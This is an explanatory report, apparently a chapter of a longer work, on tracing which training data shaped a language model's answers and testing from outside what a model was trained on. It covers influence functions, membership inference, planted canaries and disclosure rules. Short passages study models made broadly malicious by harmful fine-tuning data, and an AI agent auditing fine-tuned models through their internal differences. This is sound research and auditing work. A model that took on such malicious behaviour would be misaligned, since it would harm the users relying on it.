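*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) distinguishes corroborative attribution, the search for sources that support an output, from contributive attribution, the search for the data that shaped the model's behaviour. A link under a chatbot's answer is corroborative, and it may be all a patient needs to check the advice. But checking a claim that the answer came from reputable training sources requires contributive attribution.

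### Searching for matching text

The most direct way to trace an answer is to search the training data for its words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. The data for the largest model contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The search has five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the response that appear word for word in the training data.
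2. Keep the most distinctive ones. The tool multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps those with the lowest products. A response of 458 tokens keeps up to 23 stretches.
3. Retrieve up to 10 documents containing each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge passages from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that counts the words a document shares with the prompt and response, giving rare words more weight.

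The search takes about 4.5 seconds on average. It is fast because the software has already sorted every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary.

In one example, a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace found the same words in web pages and gave their addresses, so a user could judge the sources. For a chatbot with a curated corpus, a similar tool could show whether a sentence appears in the corpus, the pretraining data or both. Common medical advice would probably appear in both, and the match wouldn't show which one the model learned it from. Most matches also come from the pretraining data because it is so much larger. Of the 4,611 billion tokens that OLMoTrace searches, only 1.6 billion come from the final instruction and feedback stages.

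Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the output or as evidence for it. Exact matching also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on computer code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens but fell far behind another method on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because each renamed variable interrupted the match.

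### Influence functions

The most direct way to test whether an answer depends on a document is to remove the document, retrain the model and compare the answers, but doing this for billions of documents is impractical. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, use a single trained model to estimate how the answer would change.

Let ℓ(z, θ) be the loss on document z when the model has weights θ. Assume that training has found the weights that minimise the average loss over N documents. Now give document z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

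(1/N) Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ) + ε · ℓ(z, θ)

At a minimum, the gradient is zero. Before the change, the gradient of the average loss was zero. If the weights then move by a small amount Δθ, that gradient becomes approximately HΔθ, where H measures how quickly it changes. For the whole expression to have a zero gradient again,

HΔθ + ε · g_z ≈ 0, so Δθ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹g_z

Removing the document means setting ε to −1/N. The loss on the answer under investigation, called the query, then changes by about

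g_qᵀΔθ ≈ (1/N) · g_qᵀH⁻¹g_z

The score therefore has three parts:

- The query gradient, g_q, gives the rate at which the loss on the answer changes as each weight increases.
- The document gradient, g_z, gives the same rates for the loss on the document.
- The curvature, H, also called the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how strongly the training data as a whole holds the weights in place. The score uses its inverse, H⁻¹.

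A positive score means removing the document would raise the loss on the answer, making the answer less likely. Researchers often omit 1/N because it doesn't affect the ranking.

Take a model with only two weights and a query gradient of (1, 1). Document A has the gradient (3, 0) and document B has (0, 2). If H is the identity matrix, both weights have a curvature of 1 and the scores are

- A: (1 × 3) + (1 × 0) = 3
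- B: (1 × 0) + (1 × 2) = 2

Now suppose the curvature is 3 for the first weight and 1 for the second. The inverse divides the first weight's contribution by 3:

- A: (1 × 3)/3 + (1 × 0)/1 = 1
- B: (1 × 0)/3 + (1 × 2)/1 = 2

Removing document A would change the answer less than removing document B, even though A has the larger gradient, because the loss on the rest of the data curves three times as sharply along the weight A affects as along the weight B affects. A developer who ignored this curvature would wrongly credit A over B.

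### What large models force researchers to approximate

For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store or invert. The crudest solution is to replace H with the identity matrix and compare the gradients directly. K-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature with a combination of two much smaller matrices, and EK-FAC adds a correction. TrackStar compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection and estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients.

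Researchers also often scale gradients to the same length, because long documents tend to have large gradients and would otherwise rank highly for every query. In the example above, scaling both gradients to a length of 1 would make A and B tie under identity curvature.

The derivation also relies on assumptions that don't hold for language models. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that for neural networks the score describes how the trained model responds to giving a sentence more weight. It doesn't directly predict the effect of retraining without that sentence.

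The scores can still help identify text that affects what a model learns. Dai and colleagues used them to find sentences that don't contain a grammatical pattern but help a small model learn it. They removed the 60,000 highest-scoring of these sentences and retrained the model. Across 15 patterns, accuracy fell by a median of about 12 points more than when they removed similar sentences at random.

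### Tracing facts through pretraining

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues made an early attempt to trace facts through a whole pretraining corpus in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), which introduced the TrackStar method. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on 365 million web passages, about 160 billion tokens, and searched every passage for the sources of 5,415 facts.

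They measured success in two ways. First, they took the position r of the first retrieved passage that states each fact and averaged 1/r across facts. A method that always put such a passage first would score 1. Second, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

| Method | Finds passages that state the fact | Average rise in the answer's probability |
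|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| Gecko (similar meaning) | 0.636 | 0.54% |
| TrackStar (influence) | 0.338 | 2.11% |

Word search was much better at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages TrackStar found had a larger effect on the model. In a smaller test, Wikipedia sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, while the sentences TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90%.

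The second measure probably favours TrackStar, because the method and the measure both use gradients from the finished model. The measure also shows the effect a passage would have on the finished model, which may differ from its effect during pretraining. If the model learned a fact early and thoroughly, the passage that taught it may now produce almost no gradient.

Some of the influential passages suggest that the model was guessing. It correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the most influential passage was about a California professor named Alemayehu. When the question was about the native language of another man, a Dutch speaker, one influential passage mentioned only that he was born in Amsterdam. Other results were apparently noise, such as a podcast about the film *Happy Gilmore* for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded. A medical model could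 similarly infer what a drug does from the ending of its name and be right without having learned it from any document about the drug.

The passages TrackStar ranked highest stated the facts more often as models became larger and trained on more text. Today's leading models may therefore depend more on passages that state the facts than this one did.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) used retraining to test whether influence functions find the right sentences. The researchers trained a small model on Wikipedia, removed the sentences they could identify as supporting facts it had learned, and trained another model on the rest. For the capital of Poland, these would be sentences that mention both Warsaw and Poland. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mention only one of the two.

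The first model answered correctly on about 660 of the 3,221 facts well covered in Wikipedia, and the second got only 261 of those wrong. It answered the rest correctly even though a filter had removed the sentences most likely to contain them from its training data. However, the filter may have missed some of those sentences, and the multiple-choice format may have helped the model guess.

Influence functions were poor at finding the removed text, even for the 261 facts that depended on it. With the best method, no more than 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both names. With K-FAC, 66% mentioned only one. A report based on these rankings would mostly list sentences that don't contain the fact.

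### A benchmark of invented facts

It is hard to know which documents taught a model a real fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, which the model could only have learned from the fine-tuning documents. Some were functions that always return the same value, and others were rules for sending objects to a queue, such as stalled vehicles to a queue called Birch.

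The team varied the number of documents about each function and measured how many each method found. If a function had 50 documents, they counted how many of those ranked in the top 50. An influence method called TRAK found about 90% of the documents when each function had one, but less than 10% when each had 50. EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45%. When the team added documents that looked like the test questions but concerned other functions, TRAK found almost none of the right ones. BM25 did well throughout because the invented names were distinctive.

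These conditions are likely in a curated medical corpus, which may repeat one recommendation in many papers and describe many drugs in nearly the same words.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to averaging. A document's score averages over all its tokens, but only a few of them express the fact. The usual training loss makes this worse. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, then

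gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log [p/(1 − p)]

When p is 0.99, the first gradient is 1% of the second. As the model learns a fact better, the tokens that express it contribute less to the score. The team therefore used the second gradient, based on log-odds, and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. The table shows the effect on a simple comparison of gradients, with 50 documents per function and the misleading documents included.

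| Tokens counted | Usual loss | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1% of documents found | 35% |
| Ten highest-scoring | 30% | 100% |

Across six methods, the two changes together raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. Log-odds also helped on a separate set of real facts. The team removed the documents each method ranked highest and retrained the model, so a larger drop in accuracy meant a better ranking. For TRAK, using log-odds increased the drop from 8% to 40%, and for EK-FAC, both changes together increased it from 30% to 46%.

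The attribution method strongly affects which documents get credit for an answer. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients or word overlap, agreed moderately on how to rank the training data, while those that use different kinds agreed little. A developer who publishes a list of a model's most influential sources should therefore say which method produced it, and preferably check the list by retraining without those sources.

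### Following the path of training

Influence functions use only the finished weights, so they ignore when the model saw a document. Path-based methods follow the training run step by step. If a document contributed to one step, removing it from that step would change the loss on the answer by about

η · g_qᵀ · [product of (I − ηHₜ) over all later steps t] · g_z

Here η is the size of a training step, I is the identity matrix, Hₜ is the curvature at step t, and g_z is the document's gradient when the model trained on it. The product accounts for how later training shrinks or redirects the document's effect.

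Return to documents A and B, with curvatures of 3 and 1 and a step size of 0.1. Each later step multiplies A's effect by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and B's by 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Leaving out the common factor η, the scores are

- in the last step: A 3, B 2
- ten steps earlier: A 3 × 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.08, B 2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.70

Timing alone reverses the ranking. If the model were trained on A at every step of a very long run, the effects would add up to 0.1 × 3 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + …) = 1, which is A's score from the influence function.

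*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three sources of error in these estimates. The formula assumes that each step follows the gradient directly, but most developers use AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight and carries over momentum from earlier steps. The formula also treats each change as linear. Rounding and hardware add a smaller error.

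The team derived a version for AdamW and compared both formulas' estimates with the results of rerunning training with one example left out of a single step. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking.

| Model | Learning rate | Usual formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, continued pretraining | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
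| | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The remaining error grows with the learning rate and the number of later training steps. Pretraining documents have the most training after them, so path-based methods are likely to be less reliable for pretraining text than for a curated corpus added at the end.

Other methods balance accuracy against the computation required. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four of them in *Bergson*, a free software library. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on different subsets of its data 400 times, then checked how well each method's scores predicted the results.

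| Method | What it uses | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few saved versions of the model | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Final weights | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Final weights, compressed gradients | 0.184 |

MAGIC calculates the effect of each example by working backwards through the entire training run, so the user has to repeat the run and save enough information to reconstruct each step. The methods that need only the final weights did far worse, and these are the ones that researchers have applied to pretraining.

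Researchers can also estimate a document's influence by retraining the model on different subsets of the data. Datamodels trains many models on random subsets and fits a formula that predicts a model's answer from the documents in its training subset. Data Shapley averages the difference a document makes when added to subsets of the others. Calculating this exactly takes 2ⁿ training runs for n documents, or about 10³⁰¹ for the 1,000 sources behind PC Chat, so it is practical only when the documents are combined into a handful of large groups.

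Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, train one copy of a model to make one of its outputs more likely and another copy to make that output less likely. They then look for the training texts whose loss differs most between the two copies. Retraining without those texts raised the loss on the output more than retraining without the texts chosen by BM25 or TrackStar. They ran this test on only four outputs from a small model trained on 2 million tokens of literature.

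### Attribution to a concept

The methods above explain a particular piece of text. A developer may instead want to know which documents made a model cautious, or gave it a clinical manner. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the query gradient with the gradient of

vᵀa(x)

where a(x) is the model's internal state for a text x, and v is a direction that represents a concept, found for example with a linear probe. The rest of the influence formula stays the same, but the score now estimates how a document affects the strength of the concept instead of the probability of one answer.

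Fine-tuning on harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. One team fine-tuned models on mixtures of harmful and ordinary examples, ranked the examples using several methods, then retrained the models without the ones each method ranked worst. Choosing which examples to remove by concept influence reduced the harmful behaviour more than choosing them by ordinary influence functions.

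A faster method skips the gradients and calculates vᵀa(z) for each training example z. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for concept influence. Fine-tuning on the 5% of examples that looked safest by this measure in a real collection of conversations gave a harmfulness score of 0.8 out of 100, compared with about 2.3 for the full collection, with no loss in the ability to follow instructions. But the method sometimes failed when the harmful examples did not resemble the behaviour they caused, such as when training on mistakes in school mathematics made a model more malicious.

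Applying concept influence to a curated corpus might separate the documents that made a model sound like a doctor from those that changed its medical answers, but Kowal and colleagues did not test this.

### How much of an answer rests on the curated corpus

To assess a claim that a model relies on reputable sources, it would be most useful to measure how much the curated corpus and pretraining each contributed to the model's choice of one answer over another. The measurement has to focus on that choice because pretraining also supplies what either answer needs, such as English and the basic idea of a virus. Sindlinger and colleagues compare answers by subtracting a document's influence on the wrong answer from its influence on the right one. If a document only makes the model more likely to discuss the subject, its influences on the two answers largely cancel out.

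A developer can measure the corpus's overall effect without influence functions. Suppose a base model gives the myth about antibiotics nine times the probability of the correct answer. After fine-tuning on clinical guidelines and ordinary instructions, the ratio is reversed. The developer then repeats the fine-tuning without the guidelines, and the two answers are equally likely. The log-odds of the correct answer rose from −2.2 to 2.2 with the guidelines but only to 0 without them, so the guidelines account for half of the increase. The test requires one extra fine-tuning run, though the developer should repeat it with different random settings to check that the difference isn't due to chance.

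Testing pretraining data the same way would require another pretraining run without the relevant text, so researchers use influence functions to estimate the effect instead. Pretraining documents changed the base model's weights, but the answer comes from the fine-tuned weights. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (2020) therefore extended the method to cover both stages. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) adapts it to large models by assuming that fine-tuning leaves the weights close to where they started. This assumption is more plausible for a short LoRA run than for a trillion tokens of continued pretraining.

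Even exact measurements may not add up to 100%. If pretraining and the guidelines each contain enough to produce the correct answer, removing either one changes nothing, so a removal test gives both a score of zero. Data Shapley would give each half the credit. Neither result means that the guidelines were irrelevant or that half of the answer came from them. The same problem arises with individual documents. Matlin and colleagues note that the scores of separate documents don't add up to the effect of the group, so a developer can't calculate the corpus's share by summing them.

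### Who could trace an answer

Influence functions need the model's weights and the text of the documents they score. Path-based methods also need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, or the ability to repeat the training run. The table shows who typically has these.

| Who | Weights | Curated corpus | Pretraining data | What they could trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer that trained both stages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both stages |
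| A company that fine-tuned an open-weight model such as Llama or Qwen | Yes | Yes | Usually no | Its own fine-tuning |
| A company that fine-tuned a model through another firm's service | No | Yes | No | The effect of leaving documents out of its own fine-tuning |
| A customer of any of these | No | Usually no | No | Nothing by these methods |
| Anyone using a fully open model such as OLMo | Yes | Yes, if public | Yes | Both stages |

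Quirke and colleagues point out that when a developer releases only a model's final weights, others can use path-based methods only on fine-tuning they do themselves. A health company that fine-tunes such a model on its own guidelines could show which guidelines affected an answer, but not which web pages from pretraining did. The company that pretrained the model has those pages but may never see the guidelines.

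Software is less of an obstacle now. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion weights, using four graphics processors. But their speed tests covered only 512 passages of 512 tokens each, and storing gradients for a full pretraining corpus is a serious problem. The compressed gradients for the 160 billion tokens in Chang and colleagues' experiment filled 87 terabytes. At the same rate, the 22 trillion tokens used for the larger K2-Horizon models would need about 12,000 terabytes.

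Someone without the training data has to rely on membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to test whether a given text was in that data. A developer with full access could publish an attribution report, but readers would have to trust that the developer had analysed the same data it trained the model on, unless it had committed to a record of that data during training.

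## Testing from outside what a model was trained on

Membership inference means looking for signs in a model's behaviour that it was trained on a particular text. Suppose a tester suspects that a health chatbot advertised as "trained on reputable sources" also learned from a forum where people credit antibiotics with curing their colds. The tests they can run depend on what the developer makes available.

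| What the tester can see | What the tester can try |
|---|---|
| Answers only | Prompting for long word-for-word passages; comparing answers with those of known models |
| Token probabilities | Tests on single texts, whole datasets and planted strings |
| Weights | All of these, plus comparing weights and internal states with those of a base model |

Most consumer chatbots show only answers.

### Testing one text

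Training on a text lowers the model's loss on it, so the simplest test looks for unusually low loss. But a model also has low loss on stock phrases in texts it has never seen. A widely used test called Min-K%++ corrects for this by scoring each token as

z = (log p − μ) / σ

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and μ and σ are the average and spread of the log-probabilities across all the tokens it could have produced there. The test then averages the lowest-scoring tokens, for example the bottom 10%. If even these score fairly high, the model has probably seen the text.

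Any such test needs a threshold, which determines how many unused texts it wrongly flags. Carlini, Chien and colleagues argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) that researchers should report how many used texts a test finds when it flags almost no unused ones, say 0.1%. A test's average accuracy can look respectable even if it never identifies any text with confidence. The title of *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) suggests that researchers are still making this case.

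Suppose a test flags 30% of the texts a model was trained on and 1% of other texts. If a text had a 50% chance of being in the training data, a flag raises that to 97%, but the absence of a flag lowers it only to 41%, because the test misses most training texts. A flag is less conclusive when few of the candidate texts were used in training. If only one in 100 was, a flagged text has a 23% chance of being one of them.

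### Text from pretraining

The usual tests for pretraining data fall far short of 30%. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used open models whose developers had published the order of the training data. It took a copy of each model saved partway through training and compared texts the model had already trained on with texts that came later in the same shuffled sequence. The published tests it tried on Pythia models and OLMo 7B flagged between 0.6% and 2.5% of used texts at a threshold meant to flag 1% of unused ones. Even at 2.5%, a text that had a 50% chance of having been used before the test still has a 49.6% chance if the test doesn't flag it.

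Earlier studies had reported much better results because their comparison was unfair. One popular benchmark used old Wikipedia articles as the texts a model had trained on and articles written after its training as the texts it hadn't. Wang and colleagues cite a classifier that had learned to tell the old articles from the new ones by their words alone, without using a model's output. It identified 94.7% of the old articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the new ones.

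Stronger tests do somewhat better but need far more computation. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models on random halves of a collection of web text. They could then compare the tested model's loss on any text with the losses of models that had and hadn't trained on it. They report the AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random text from the training data above a random text that wasn't in it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With one pass through the data, as is common in pretraining, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model size and was 0.553 for the largest model, which had a billion weights. Training on half as much data twice raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744 in a small model.

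Repetition matters even more when a text appears in many places. In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted texts a random number of times into the pretraining data of a model with 8 billion weights. The table shows the AUC of the best of four simple tests.

| Copies among 500 billion tokens | Book passages | Invented biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
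| 4 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A forum post that appeared once in pretraining is therefore nearly impossible to detect. A famous passage from a guideline might be easy to detect, but only because many websites copied it. The test can't show which of those sites the developer used.

### Text from fine-tuning

Small fine-tuning sets leave much clearer evidence, especially when the tester can compare the model with its base. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) look only at positions where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong. Training adjusts the model most strongly on tokens it predicts badly, so if a text was in the training set, the correct tokens at these positions should mostly have become more likely. The score is P/N, where P is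 the sum of the increases in the correct tokens' log-probabilities from the base model to the fine-tuned one, and N is the sum of the decreases. If fine-tuning raised two such tokens by 0.8 and 0.4 and lowered a third by 0.3, the score is 1.2/0.3 = 4.

They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 news passages, about 1.3 million tokens. The table shows how many of those passages the test found while wrongly flagging 1% of passages not used in fine-tuning.

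| Model | All weights trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

Fine-tuning data is harder to detect when the fine-tuning is large-scale. In *WildTrace* (2026), Zhang, Liu and Wei put an OLMo 3 base model through a realistic sequence of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million examples, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. The best of 13 tests had an average AUC of 0.558, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. It reached 0.758 on general questions used in supervised fine-tuning, but no test did much better than guessing on data from preference training or reinforcement learning.

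These tests therefore work best on a small curated corpus, which a developer is usually willing to advertise, and worst on the pretraining text, which a buyer has more reason to worry about. For example, a medical publisher might confirm that a company fine-tuned a model on its articles, but a patient could rarely find out whether the base model was trained on a particular forum post.

### Testing a whole dataset

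Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many texts. The tester scores how familiar each text is to the model, using a suspect set and a held-out set that the developer can't have used, then checks whether the suspect set scores higher on average. If training shifts the scores by a tenth of a standard deviation, one text's score provides almost no evidence. With 2,000 texts in each set, the same shift is about 3.2 standard errors, which chance would produce less than once in a thousand tests.

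But any other small difference between the sets also becomes statistically significant. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Pythia model on a random selection of one blogger's posts and ran the standard test on posts they had left out. In all five settings, the test falsely indicated that the model had trained on the left-out posts, with p-values of 0.002 or less. Each post had its own subject and vocabulary, so even a random split left the two sets slightly different.

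Zhao and colleagues address this by generating the held-out set. They train a text generator on the suspect documents and use it to write new endings for passages from them. One classifier then separates real text from generated text using the wording alone, and another also uses the tested model's scores. If the second classifier does better, the scores must contain evidence of training that the wording doesn't. The team reports high detection rates with few false positives.

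Other versions relax different requirements. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) compares the tested model with reference models known not to have trained on the dataset, but it excludes cases where a developer used fewer than half of the samples. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) works without probabilities. It fine-tunes the tested model on part of the dataset and measures how much its completions of the rest change, since a model previously trained on the material should recover it more easily. The tester still needs unseen text for calibration and a service that allows fine-tuning.

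### Why the false-positive rate is so hard to establish

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, object to using such tests as proof. To accuse a developer fairly, a tester has to know how often the test would flag the text in models that had not trained on it. Measuring that directly would mean retraining the commercial model many times without the text, which outsiders lack the data and money to do.

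Testers usually substitute other texts known to be absent from the training data, but these may differ from the suspect text in date, subject or style. Even an author's unpublished drafts don't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the novels would still predict "Harry Potter" far more readily than "Leo Osborne", because reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan sites began using the name after the book was published.

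The same problem applies to a well-known medical guideline. News reports and patient leaflets repeat its recommendations, so a model could have learned its wording from them without having trained on the guideline itself. An unpublished draft wouldn't be a fair comparison.

The objection is about how certain the evidence is. A test with an unknown error rate can still give a reason to investigate, but a company could reasonably reject a public accusation based on such a test.

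### Texts planted in advance

A publisher who prepares before releasing a text can get a known error rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a random string, called a canary, that nobody is likely to quote. Suppose a forum's owner generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and hides it in the site's pages. Later, the owner checks how probable a model finds each of the 1,000. If the model didn't train on those pages, the published string is no more likely than any other to rank near the top, so

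false-positive rate ≤ k / 1,000

when the owner counts a place in the top k as a detection. A place in the top ten would happen by chance at most 1% of the time, whatever the model's training data or design. The formula doesn't guarantee that a model will remember the string, and a developer who cleans web pages before training may remove it.

Planted wording is harder to remove than a hidden string. In *STAMP Your Content* (2025), a content owner makes several rewordings of each document, with a statistical pattern in the choice of words, and publishes only one. The owner tests whether a model finds the published versions more probable than the private ones. The method detected four test sets that each appeared once in 6.7 billion tokens of pretraining data and made up less than 0.001% of it, and it gave no false alarms on existing models that hadn't seen the texts. Ordinary tests on single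 documents did no better than chance in the same experiment. STAMP's advantage comes from comparing many pairs of texts with the same meaning.

Recitation can also be strong evidence that a model was trained on a text, and it requires no preparation. If a short prompt makes a chatbot reproduce several distinctive sentences from a forum post, coincidence is unlikely to explain it, although the model may have been trained on a copy from another site. Models never recite most of their training text. In one of Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-weight models, recitation of Wikipedia passages became noticeable only when the training data contained 16 copies, whereas the loss already differed at four.

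### Identifying the base model

A tester who can't identify individual training documents may still be able to identify the base model, and therefore the kind of data it was trained on. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) note in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuned models' weights usually stay very close to those of their base models. If a model's weights are published, a tester can compare them with those of each open base model of the same size and design.

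LoRA leaves an especially clear pattern. If a developer has merged a rank-16 update into a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, subtracting the correct base model's matrix leaves a difference of rank 16, apart from rounding, whereas subtracting an unrelated model's matrix would leave one of rank close to 5,120. A developer could disguise the match by reordering the model's internal units without changing its answers, so a tester has to check for reorderings too.

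A tester who doesn't have a model's weights can compare its answers or token probabilities with those of candidate base models to find which one it was built from. The false-positive rate is easier to estimate than in membership inference, because the tester can try the method on many unrelated models. Models from different companies are harder to tell apart when they answer alike because they trained on similar web text or on each other's outputs. A base model that its developer never released won't be among the candidates.

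Unusual abilities can also reveal which base model a developer used. In 2024 the student developers of Llama 3-V, a model that reads images, withdrew it and apologised after the team behind the Chinese model MiniCPM showed that the two models closely matched. Both could read characters from ancient bamboo slips, an ability MiniCPM had learned from images its developers had not published.

If a test matched a health chatbot to a general model such as Llama or Qwen, that would refute the claim that the chatbot was "trained on reputable sources", if the claim means only those sources, because general models learned from the general web. The match wouldn't show which web pages still affect the chatbot's answers.

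### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Comparing a fine-tuned model's internal states with those of its base model can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues ran both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' internal states in the middle layer. They then translated these averages into words, and also added them to the fine-tuned model's states while it wrote. For a model trained on false claims about baking, the words included "culinary", and with the averages added, the model answered a request for a joke with something like a recipe.

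The team had an AI agent try to work out the purposes of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models without seeing their training data. When the agent had the internal differences and could ask the models five questions, it identified the general purpose of 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the purpose of 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the internal differences got most of the details right for only 30% of the models.

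These traces seem to come from overfitting to documents that all have the same subject. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text made the traces too faint for the agent to reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. Broad fine-tuning, like that used to produce a chat assistant, left little or no trace. The 40,000 web documents that Slocum and colleagues mixed into their training could therefore have hidden most of the traces.

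The traces also reveal more about the subject of the training data than about its quality. Six of the models had trained on harmful material such as bad medical advice or risky financial tips. Using only the internal differences, the agent reliably noticed bad training data or strange behaviour in three of them. A strong medical trace in a chatbot would be good evidence of medical fine-tuning, but not evidence that the text came from journals.

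### Showing that a source was left out

Failing to detect a source is evidence that the developer left it out only if the test would probably have found it. Suppose a developer used 20 forum posts, and a tester checks all 20 independently. A test that catches 30% of used texts would miss all 20 less than 0.1% of the time. A test that catches 2.5%, the highest rate in Wang and colleagues' experiments, would miss all 20 60% of the time.

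*Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for positive evidence that a model wasn't trained on a set of documents. Two language models that haven't trained on the documents tend to rank them similarly by how hard they are to predict. For a set of PubMed texts, the rankings of two small Pythia models had a correlation of 0.84. After one model trained on a mixture that included those texts, the correlation fell to 0.33.

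The tester needs a reference model known not to have seen the dataset, such as one released before the dataset existed. The tester fine-tunes a copy of the reference on the dataset and also trains it to imitate the model under investigation. If the investigated model's ranking is closer to the original reference's than to the copy's, the developer probably didn't train on the dataset. Shetty and colleagues report that the test correctly ruled out use for every dataset they tried, with as few as 100 documents.

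This could support a claim such as "we did not train on this forum". But a claim to have trained on "only reputable sources" also covers every other site, including those the tester has never heard of. Checking 10,000 texts of 500 tokens each would cover 5 million tokens, about a millionth of the amount used to pretrain the smallest K2-Horizon model.

Even if a perfect test found no pages the model was trained on in a random sample of 30,000 from a crawl of a billion, the model could still have been trained on almost 100,000 pages in the crawl, by the same arithmetic as for rare chatbot failures. Real tests miss many of the pages a model was trained on, so the number could be higher.

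One well-supported detection is enough to refute the claim that a model was trained only on reputable sources. For example, a string planted on a forum would refute it if the string appeared near the top of the ranking. Clean results can't prove the claim, however many there are, because the developer might have used a source that hasn't been tested. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists the verification of training data among the field's unsolved problems. To confirm the claim, a checker would need a full list of the training data and proof that nothing is missing from it, and both require the developer's cooperation.

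## What developers disclose and what the law requires

Only a model's developer can provide a complete list of its training data. What developers publish ranges from detailed lists to a sentence or two. The European Union and California now require many developers to publish at least a summary.

### Four statements

In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open model trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The programmer Willison (2026) found almost nothing of interest in its training-data documentation. In the main sentence, the company says it used "publicly available content obtained from the open internet and publicly accessible data repositories". This description covers any public content, whether or not it is reliable, so both medical guidelines and forum posts would fit.

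Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) is longer but hardly more specific. It gives the size of the company's datasets as 4 to 5 petabytes and describes them as public, licensed or proprietary, but doesn't name any. It does distinguish pretraining, for which the company collects outside datasets, from fine-tuning, which uses the company's own datasets and information from its products.

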